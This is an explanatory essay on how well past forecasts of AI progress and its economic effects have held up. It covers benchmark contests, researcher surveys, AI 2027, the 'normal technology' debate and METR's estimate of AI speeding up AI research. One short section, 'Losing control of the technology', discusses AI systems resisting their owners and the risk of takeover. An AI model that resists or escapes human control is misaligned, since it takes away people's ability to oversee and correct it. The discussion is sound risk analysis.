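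Much of the remaining delay in driverless ride-hailing comes from expanding city by city. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, a forecaster compares AI to a battery that charges quickly and discharges slowly. He expects nearly all ride-hailing trips to be driverless eventually, but thinks local regulations will keep the share below 7% in the United States in 2027.

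### What the 47% figure meant

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University estimated that 47% of American employment was at high risk of automation. They meant that computers could potentially do these jobs within an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two". They did not estimate how many jobs employers would automate or how many new ones would appear, but newspapers often turned the figure into a prediction that almost half of all jobs would disappear.

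To estimate how many US jobs computers could take over, Carl Benedikt Frey, Michael Osborne and a group of machine-learning researchers first judged whether computers could fully take over each of 70 occupations. Frey and Osborne then trained a statistical model on those judgments, using official descriptions of the skills each job needed, and applied it to 702 occupations. The occupations to which the model gave more than a 70% chance of being automatable employed 47% of US workers. This figure therefore extends the opinions of a few experts in 2013 to the whole economy.

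American employers had about 136 million people on their payrolls in 2013 and about 158 million in 2025. This growth refutes the newspapers' version of the forecast but not the original, because a job can be automatable long before anyone automates it. The forecast's earliest and latest dates are 2023 and 2033, so it is still partly open. The number of telemarketers, rated 99% likely to be automatable, fell by more than half in ten years, while the number of accountants, rated 94% likely, rose by about a quarter.

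The forecast's ranking of occupations has proved less accurate than its total. The model gave application software developers and authors only about a 4% chance of being automated, because their work seemed to need creativity. Programming and writing turned out to be among the first skilled work that AI could do well, so these estimates were far too low, even though the forecast is famous for exaggerating automation.

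### Steinhardt's contest

Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid for a forecasting contest in August 2021. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind predicted the best score any AI system would reach on four tests, or benchmarks, by June of each of the next four years. Each benchmark had a $5,000 prize pool. The MATH benchmark consists of problems from mathematics contests, and the MMLU benchmark consists of multiple-choice exam questions from high school to postgraduate level. The third tested whether AI could recognise actions in videos, and the fourth tested whether it could classify pictures altered to fool it.

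The forecasters predicted that the record on MATH would rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%, as Steinhardt reports in *AI forecasting one year in*. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, and the result was about 68%. They had given very little probability to scores that high on either test. Progress was somewhat faster than they had predicted on video and somewhat slower on altered pictures.

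Google announced the 50.3% result on MATH on 30 June 2022, the day the forecasts came due. A day earlier the record was about 7%, and anyone scoring the contest would have concluded that the forecasters were too optimistic about mathematics. Results on a single date are therefore weak evidence about forecasters' judgment. However, other evidence supports Steinhardt's conclusion. He had paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast of MATH performance in 2026 from Samotsvety, a group with a good record, and by June 2022 AI had reached the group's 75th-percentile forecast for 2026.

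Steinhardt himself had thought the contest forecasts were aggressive. When his group released MATH, at least one person called it pointless because the problems were so far beyond what AI could do. He then registered his own forecasts for June 2023, which did much better. *AI forecasting two years in* reports that the MATH result fell at the 41st percentile of his distribution and the MMLU result at the 66th. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did about as well. Hypermind's forecasters again put far too little probability on the actual MMLU score, even though Steinhardt had publicly said their prediction looked too low.

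The official result for 2023 on the MATH benchmark was 69.6%, under rules that banned calculators. Within weeks, researchers reported 84.3% for a version of GPT-4 that could write and run programs. Forecasters had to predict both AI's progress and which kinds of progress would count under the rules.

### The 2022 tournament and Olympiad gold

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger tournament in 2022, with 169 participants. Some were specialists in subjects such as AI and climate change, and others were "superforecasters", who had done unusually well in earlier contests. They answered 172 questions, 38 of which had known answers by 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI went on to achieve.

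| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The median superforecaster expected AI to reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and the median specialist expected it in 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind both did so in July 2025, each solving five of the six problems.

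No single row proves that the forecasters were wrong, because unlikely things happen. The four outcomes were also not independent, since the same improvement in language models lay behind all of them. Treating them as independent gives all four together a probability of about 1 in 32,000 on the superforecasters' forecasts and 1 in 500 on the specialists', which exaggerates the failure. Still, the table is strong evidence that both groups underestimated that improvement.

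The forecasters were cautious about AI but too optimistic about some other technologies. The median superforecaster's prediction of how much carbon dioxide machines would capture from the air in 2024 was 32 times the actual amount, and the median specialist's was 60 times. Both groups also expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did. Those technologies need plants that take years to build, whereas an AI laboratory can raise a benchmark score with one new model.

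Over all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individuals' forecasts, but no more accurate than extending the trend. Accuracy on the short-term questions was almost uncorrelated with people's views on whether AI or anything else would cause a catastrophe by 2100, so the results don't show whose long-term fears deserve more trust.

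### Surveys of AI researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run three surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It asked when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and when they could do every occupation. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the years by which the combined forecast gave each milestone a 50% chance.

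| Survey | Replies | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2138 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 |

None of these dates has arrived, but the answers are seriously inconsistent. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation. Yet in 2023 researchers expected machines to be able to do every occupation about 70 years later than every task. Both questions were about what would be feasible, not what employers would adopt. The answers also depended on how the survey asked for a probability. Researchers who had to name a year for each probability gave machines an even chance of doing every task within 17 years, while those who had to give a probability for each year gave an even chance within 34 years.

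The forecast dates barely changed between 2016 and 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a date of 2060 from a separate survey in 2019. Within a year or so of ChatGPT's release, the forecast date for AI to do every task moved 13 years closer. Researchers who had already expected something like ChatGPT would have had little reason to change their forecasts so much.

The surveys' shorter-term questions are easier to score. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the 2016 forecasts with what had happened since. Researchers gave AI an even chance of matching the best students in the Putnam, an American university mathematics contest, by 2051. In November 2025, about 25 years earlier than forecast, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its model had scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 paper, on which the best student scored 90.

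Researchers' forecasts for some other tasks were too early. They expected AI to handle telephone banking as well as a human by 2022, but Asterisk found that it had not. They also expected robots to fold laundry as well as a shop assistant by about 2022. When Grace and colleagues repeated 18 of the 2016 questions, researchers gave later dates for 15. So before ChatGPT, researchers overestimated how soon AI would learn many everyday skills, even though they had underestimated its progress in difficult mathematics.

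### The Riemann hypothesis and three ways to ask

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's AI model Claude (*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, Understanding AI, November 2026). The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns the distribution of prime numbers and is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize. Three groups had forecast when AI would solve such a problem, but their questions differed.

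| Question | Forecast | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: AI solves a long-standing problem, such as a Millennium problem, with no further human input | Even odds by about 2050 | The Riemann proof does not qualify, because Alpöge guided the work |
| Expert panel, 2025: AI solves a Millennium problem or substantially assists | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 | Happened in 2026 |
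| Metaculus: AI solves one independently and a peer-reviewed journal publishes the result | Median of December 2035 | Still open |

The first row comes from VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks*, which gives the wait as 27 years. The panel's 60% comes from Tetlock and Karger's *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), and its 20% from Bazir's *LEAP experts forecast 18% of work hours AI-assisted by 2030*. The median in the table from Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) is based on answers from only 17 people, who gave a 26.5% chance of a solution before 2030.

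The panel's forecast was too cautious. An event with a 20% chance is not a great surprise, but this one happened within about a year, and 20% spread evenly over five years is only about 4% a year. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems in the 25 years since the prizes began, which is also 4% a year. The superforecaster who compared AI to a battery mentioned that one solution, but it was little evidence for a forecast. Human mathematicians were a poor reference class for the question because their abilities had not been improving from year to year.

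Alpöge's part in the proof makes the other two rows hard to interpret. He guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). Under strict scoring, both questions stay open, but few of the researchers who chose 2050 can have expected AI to come this close in 2026.

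### Forecasts made since 2025

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI takes over AI research and becomes superintelligent by the end of 2027. They included many numbers so that people could check it, and have since graded it themselves. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) found in February that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted speed. By August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) put the figure at 70% to 90%.

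The scenario's worst early miss was on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs. It predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by the middle of 2025, but the score reached only 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's yearly revenue was about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion. Kokotajlo and Lifland had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but found a lead of two months at most. By August they counted public concern about AI as their biggest numerical error, since the survey they had chosen showed no rise. China had also not merged its AI companies into one national project, which the scenario predicted it would do by mid-2026.

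People who grade their own forecasts may be generous, and the overall figure depends on how they combine the measures. In February, averaging the individual predictions gave 75% instead of 65%. One commenter on *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025* (2025) pointed out that the scenario was always faster than its authors' median forecast. The forecasters may so have been more accurate than 65% suggests, but a reader cannot fairly credit them with both the bold scenario and the more cautious median.

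In a survey about AI in 2025 by the website AI Digest, the average forecast was about right on benchmarks, too low on revenue and too high on public concern, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner imagined revenue of about $100 billion a year by this point, but *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) cites $60 billion as the most generous estimate in March 2026.

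The annual State of AI Report has graded 69 of its own one-year forecasts since 2018. It counts 33 (48%) as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. Asimov and Clarke had similar success rates when forecasting decades ahead. But one-year forecasts can be much more specific, so the similar rates don't show that forecasting decades ahead is just as easy.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress too. In its monthly survey for April 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of 339 experts how long a software task AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The median forecast was 3.4 hours, up from 1.5. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR, the group that measures this, reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a new Anthropic model. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*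 (2026) reports that the experts gave even odds of AI reaching 8 hours by 2030. Going from 3.1 hours to 8 takes 1.4 doublings, so AI would reach 8 hours early in 2027 if it kept to the doubling time of about seven months that METR had found earlier.

### What company leaders said about code and jobs

In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months and nearly all of it within a year. By that autumn he said it was writing about 90% of the code at Anthropic. The forecast was roughly right if he meant only his own company, but most other companies were far below 90%, so it was wrong for code in general. By late 2026 AI was writing most of the code at the leading AI laboratories.

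AI can write most of a programmer's code without doing most of the programmer's work. If programmers spend half their time writing code and AI takes over 90% of that, they save 45% of their time and get 1.8 times as much done (1 ÷ 0.55). The gain isn't larger because they still have to decide what to build and check that it works. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic's staff estimated a much larger gain, about fourfold on average. METR had measured gains of only 4% to 20% in a study of other programmers, though it thought those figures were too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part.

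In May 2025 Amodei also warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. American unemployment was about 4.3% in early 2026. The one-year version of the forecast is wrong, but the five-year version could still prove correct by 2030.

Sebastian Siemiatkowski, who runs the payments company Klarna, said in 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 customer-service agents. In 2025 Klarna started hiring people for customer service again, because he thought the quality had fallen.

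Young workers may be an exception. In August 2025 Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen reported from payroll records that employment among Americans aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to other workers since late 2022. Interest rates rose and technology firms cut back over the same period, so AI may not have caused all of the decline. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development*, the median expert expected workers with at most a year's experience to stay near their current low as a share of new hires at large technology firms.

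### Were capability forecasts too cautious and forecasts about work too bold?

AI's ability to do paid work has recently improved very quickly. The *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, October 2025) tested AI agents on real freelance projects in fields such as design, architecture and video. People judged whether a client would accept the result as at least equal to a professional's, and the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) reported 41.3% for the company's newest model. Two other leading models scored about 21%, so much of the increase came from one release, as did the 2022 jump on MATH.

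No comparable change has appeared in employment as a whole. Together with the Olympiad, MATH and the Riemann hypothesis, this suggests that people have recently underestimated what AI could do and overestimated its effect on jobs. The pattern fits many of the cases above, with several exceptions.

Simon, Hinton and the car executives all expected AI to do a particular kind of work long before it could. The forecasts about laundry, telephone banking, altered pictures and SWE-bench were also too early. Forecasters were most clearly too cautious about mathematics and exams, where developers can check results with a computer or an answer key and train AI on huge numbers of examples. Progress was slower where AI had to handle objects or cope with rare and confusing situations, such as a child running into the road.

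Some forecasts about AI's use were too cautious. Forecasters in the AI Digest survey were about right on benchmarks but predicted only about half of the AI companies' actual revenue. Frey and Osborne rated programmers and writers at low risk of automation, and AI Impacts' respondents did not expect every occupation to be automated until the 22nd century.

The comparison also mixes two kinds of forecaster. Most of the cautious capability forecasts are medians from contests and surveys, in which a few hundred people answered a question that someone else had chosen. The bold forecasts about jobs come mostly from individuals who made headlines, some of whom were selling AI. If an executive had predicted in 2025 that unemployment would hardly change, the forecast would have been forgotten. The difference may therefore reflect who made the forecasts as much as which subject is harder to predict.

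A fairer test would have the same people forecast both what AI can do and how much people use it, as the Forecasting Research Institute's panel does. Its experts have already been too cautious about AI's progress on the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. In 2025 they also predicted that AI would assist in 18% of American work hours by 2030, about four times the share at the time.

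## Whether transformative AI will follow the earlier pattern

Factories had electric motors for decades before productivity rose, and online shopping spread much later than forecasters expected. Forecasters disagree about whether AI will face similar delays. Some expect its effects to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity's did. Others think AI will remove the delays, partly by doing AI research itself.

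### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued for continuity in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies too, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. They see AI as a tool that people can and should stay in control of, not something like a new species, and expect its large economic effects to take decades. They call this their median outcome and give no probabilities.

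*AI as Normal Technology* separates the development of new AI methods, the design of products that use them, and the adoption of those products, which in time changes organisations and laws. In an example from the law review site Jotwell, building a better language model is invention, turning it into a legal research tool is innovation, and getting large numbers of law firms to use the tool is diffusion. Narayanan's slides, which have the same title as the paper, list what limits the speed of each stage. A product must be reliable as well as capable, people need time to learn it, and firms and laws have to change. A model that passes the bar exam has completed only the first stage, because lawyers' daily work is different from answering exam questions.

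The slides also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. About 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. If it saved a quarter of the time in those hours, labour productivity would rise by 0.125% to 0.875%. Use has grown since then, but counting users is still a poor way to measure how much of their work has changed.

Narayanan adds that AI has finished learning from the internet and must now learn by doing, so slow adoption would also slow invention. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts this with the scenario *AI 2027*, in which a company develops superintelligence in relative isolation. Recent progress in mathematics fits isolated development better, because a computer can check a proof without customers using the AI. This progress also weakens Narayanan's claim that most tasks are unlike chess, where machines far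 surpass people. His example of medical research, which he says is limited by missing knowledge rather than by thinking power, has held up better because someone still has to run the experiments.

### The missing quadrant

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan restated the position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), which announced a research organisation called STABL. They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. But they still think the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI affects society.

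Kapoor and his colleagues place people on a chart with two axes: how seriously they take AI's potential and how seriously they take the bottlenecks. Many heads of AI companies, who expect a century of progress within a few years, are high on the first axis and low on the second. So are some of the industry's strongest critics, who see slowing AI's development as the main way to stay safe. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions from AI are low on the first axis and high on the second. Kapoor and his colleagues take both seriously, and think too few others do.

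They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the resulting papers. This is direct evidence about the skill that matters most here, but the test used 2026 agents, and the team plans to repeat it with better ones.

The technology analyst Benedict Evans makes a similar forecast based on the history of computing. In his *AI Eats the World* presentations, he compares AI with the PC, the web and the smartphone. Companies first used each of these platforms to do familiar things slightly better, then built products that had been impossible before, and the early leaders often lost. Evans also sees a problem with the comparison, because engineers in 1995 knew roughly how fast a telephone line could carry data, but nobody has a comparable theory of how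 good AI models can become.

### Why AI might break the pattern

Holden Karnofsky argues that the agricultural and industrial revolutions are a better reference class than the internet. In his 2021 blog series *The Most Important Century*, he points out that economic growth of a few percent a year feels normal only because nobody alive has known anything else. At 2% a year, the world economy would be about 3 × 10⁷⁰ times its present size in 8,200 years, more than the likely number of atoms in the galaxy. Today's growth rate must therefore be temporary. Growth was also far slower for most of history. The economist Robin Hanson estimates that the world economy doubled about every 900 years under farming and doubles about every 15 years under industry.

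Karnofsky also suggests a cause. For most of history, more food supported more people, who had more ideas, which produced more food. The loop broke when richer families began having fewer children. If companies could turn money into researchers by buying chips, it would start again, and each doubling of the economy could take less time than the one before. Suppose the first took 20 years and each later one took half as long:

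20 + 10 + 5 + 2.5 + … = 40

The economy would double infinitely many times within 40 years, so physical limits would have to stop the growth before then. If the difficulty of finding new ideas rose fast enough, each doubling would instead take longer than the last.

The resemblance has a causal explanation, but there are only two examples in the class, and estimates of ancient growth involve a great deal of guesswork. The loop also requires AI that can replace researchers almost completely. If people still have to do an essential part of the work, the number of people available limits the loop.

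Jakob Nielsen, a software usability specialist, argues in *How Big Is AI?* that AI might also speed up its own adoption. Farming took roughly 6,000 years to spread from the Levant to Denmark, but AI can teach people to use it, rewrite the procedures it has to fit into and help set up the next system. This difference is important because the need to reorganise delayed electrification inside factories. However, managers might keep old procedures that still work, as factory owners kept their old plants, even if AI could draft new ones in an afternoon. New firms have nothing to reorganise, so they may change an industry faster than existing companies do.

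Most earlier machines left work that people did better, as cash machines left bank tellers with loans to sell. If AI could do the new jobs as well as it did the old ones, displaced workers would have no work to move into. Narayanan expects people to move into specifying and supervising what AI does. That would work as long as people supervise better than another AI system would. Present models are a poor test of either view. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, who expects superintelligence by 2030, acknowledges in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that the models' weak ability to learn limits how productive they are in real jobs.

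### Is AI already speeding up AI research?

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, studying how much AI was speeding up the company's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR interviewed about fifteen employees, examined internal data and took no payment. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

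METR's main measure, an index of benchmark scores, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other ways of analysing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from developers other than Anthropic reduced the figure to 1.4, either because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities or because it tunes its models to benchmarks less than others do. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration.

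Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, as METR discloses in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. The redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The finding still surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz reports that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

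Doubling overall progress requires researchers to work much more than twice as fast, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study. AI improves because companies use more computing power to train it and because researchers find better algorithms. Suppose each normally supplies half of the progress. If computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, progress in algorithms must triple for the total to double:

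0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2

Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that these matter equally, so progress grows with the square root of the researchers' speed. Tripling progress therefore requires them to work 3² = 9 times as fast. Allowing for uncertainty gives a range of about four to nine times. Cotra raises the estimate to about ten because researchers use up the easy ideas sooner when they work faster.

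Anthropic's staff estimate their own gain at about twelvefold, which Cotra finds surprisingly close. The agreement is weak support, since people have previously misjudged how much time AI saves them, and the square root is an assumption. If researchers' work mattered twice as much as experiments, they would need to work only about five times as fast to triple progress (3^1.5 ≈ 5.2).

Patel found this evidence persuasive. Earlier in 2026 he would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), he writes that AI as good as the best human AI researchers is at most a couple of years away, and that AI will match the best experts in every field by 2030.

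Patel draws mainly on mathematics, where AI went from struggling with high school competitions in 2024 to solving a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours in 2026. He accepts the philosopher Toby Ord's point that there is little evidence that AI can ask powerful new questions, but replies that persistent trial and error is more useful to AI companies, which mostly want whatever makes a model better, than to mathematicians, who want understanding. That is a good reason to expect AI to speed up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the resulting systems will quickly master law, medicine or management, where results take longer to appear and are harder to check.

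### The bottleneck calculation

Suppose a project takes 100 days and AI makes a share *s* of the work instant. The rest still takes 100 × (1 − *s*) days, so the whole project goes 1/(1 − *s*) times as fast. Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law.

| Share of the work that becomes instant | Speed-up of the whole |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 95% | 20 times |
| 99% | 100 times |

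People who expect continuity emphasise the work that would remain after AI speeds up part of a process. Suppose a new drug takes twelve years, five to discover and seven to test in people. Instant discovery would still leave seven years of trials, making the whole process only 1.7 times faster. Kapoor and his colleagues criticise people who stop at this calculation, and ask how to speed up the trials too. Halving the trial time as well would make the process 3.4 times faster.

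People who expect a break emphasise how quickly the speed rises in the last rows of the table. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points but multiplies the speed by another factor of ten. A very large gain could therefore come right after a long period of modest ones. They also expect AI to take over the remaining steps, so they do not treat *s* as fixed.

According to Patel, Anthropic reported in September that its model Claude "leads" more than 26% of the company's AI research work, up from under 1% in February. If that share of working time fell to zero and nothing else changed, research would go 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). A tenfold gain for researchers would therefore have to come mostly from AI helping with work that people still lead.

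The central disagreement is about computing power. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Ege Erdil of Google DeepMind and Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the writers of *AI 2027*, discussed a feedback loop in which AI systems keep finding more efficient ways to use a fixed stock of chips, until perhaps ten years of progress take six months. For this 20-fold speed-up, AI would have to eliminate 95% of the time that progress now takes, including the time researchers spend waiting for experiments.

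Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, because he thinks the evidence for such a long-running loop is insufficient. Kokotajlo puts it above 50%, and thinks it slightly more likely than not that companies will fully automate AI research in 2027. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he does not expect AI to stall. If progress requires many more chips and power stations, it will go only as fast as people can build them.

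Cotra's square-root rule sets no limit on how much research can speed up, because researchers who work 100 times as fast always make ten times as much progress. Under Amdahl's law, if experiments take up half of the research time and nobody can shorten them, even infinitely fast researchers could only double the pace. Cotra estimates that progress in algorithms is already two to three times as fast as before. If this is right, experiments must take up less than half of the time, or AI must be helping researchers learn more from each one. The public evidence is too uncertain to rule out the simpler explanation that the estimate is too high.

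### Losing control of the technology

People forecasting the internet or the cloud did not have to consider whether the technology would resist its owners. Computer worms spread without permission, but they did not make plans or respond to people's attempts to remove them. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, thinks there is a one in three chance that superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year if nobody slows development. Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports that Christiano also sees a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can. Kokotajlo expects people to lose control of AI within a couple of years unless the companies slow down substantially.

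Earlier technologies provide no useful base rate for AI taking control from people, because factory motors, phones and cloud servers could not have done so. Slow adoption would also give less protection than usual, since a company could lose control of a system in its own laboratory before selling it to anyone.

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) compares AI to nuclear weapons for its risks, to the Industrial Revolution for its economic effects and to the history of computing for its continuity. Makrehchi finds that societies eventually absorbed every past upheaval, including the Black Death and the atomic bomb. This is only mildly reassuring, because only a civilisation that had survived all of those upheavals could look back and make that finding.

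### One question, three reference classes

Starting from the 1.5% yearly productivity growth of 2005 to 2019, the table uses three reference classes to estimate how much more an American worker will produce per hour in 2046 than in 2026.

| Reference class | What the forecaster assumes | Output per hour in 2046 (2026 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Factory electrification | The boom starts 38 years after ChatGPT, in 2060, and growth stays at 1.5% until then | 135 |
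| The internet | Growth doubles to 3% for ten years, then returns to 1.5% | 156 |
| Agricultural and industrial revolutions | Growth stays at 1.5% until 2036, then rises tenfold to 15% | 470 |

A tenfold rise is cautious for the last class, since Hanson's figures imply that growth rose about 60-fold between the farming and industrial eras. But the same history supports a very low forecast. By Nielsen's figures, world output per person rose from $1,140 in 1800 to about $2,180 in 1900, or 0.65% a year. At that rate the answer for 2046 would be 114, lower than for either of the other classes. The forecast depends heavily on whether the forecaster applies the growth rate of the Industrial Revolution or the factor by which growth increased.

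Nielsen prefers this class and expects AI to double living standards in 10 to 20 years and multiply them by ten in about 30. The doubling requires growth of 3.5% to 7% a year, and the tenfold increase requires an average of about 8% a year. These numbers don't follow from either reading of the Industrial Revolution, so they reflect Nielsen's judgment about AI more than the history.

Electrification and the internet are reasonable guides for AI that helps people do their jobs, because people then have to change how they work. The earlier revolutions become relevant if AI can replace most workers and researchers, since only then would Karnofsky's loop restart. Choosing between these reference classes therefore requires a forecast of what AI will be able to do, which we can't get from history.

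### Evidence that would favour each side

Several measurements could help settle the dispute by about 2030.

| Measurement | Favours continuity | Favours a break |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of progress at leading AI companies, allowing for growth in computing power | Stays near twice the old rate or falls back | Keeps rising, to four times or more |
| Research papers that AI agents write on open-ended questions | Expert reviewers keep rejecting them | Reviewers regularly accept them |
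| Yearly growth in US output per hour | 1.5% to 3% | Above 5% for several years |
| Firms built around AI | They compete with existing firms but still need many employees | They take over whole industries with very few employees |

The first two rows should provide evidence sooner than the others. Slow productivity growth until 2030 would fit the continuity view, but it would also fit a break in 2032. Fast progress inside AI companies would refute Kapoor and his colleagues only if changes in the wider economy followed much sooner than they expect.

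Erdil gives about a 20% chance of an explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and Kokotajlo gives at least 50%. Erdil therefore gives about an 80% chance that no such explosion happens by then, and Kokotajlo at most 50%. If none happens, someone who had trusted the two debaters equally should raise their confidence in Erdil's view from 50% to about 62% (0.8 ÷ 1.3), or somewhat more if Kokotajlo's figure was well above 50%.

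Erdil also made shorter-term predictions. He expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online store, and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected laundry-folding robots by about 2022, so success at this by 2027 would be useful evidence that AI is improving at physical work as well as mathematics.

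Much of the evidence about research speed will be hard for outsiders to see. Mowshowitz notes that someone looking only at public models could conclude that progress had not sped up, apart from one jump, and that the acceleration became clear only after METR included Anthropic's internal models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the tests are also becoming less informative as models improve. Company reports may also lag behind progress. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.
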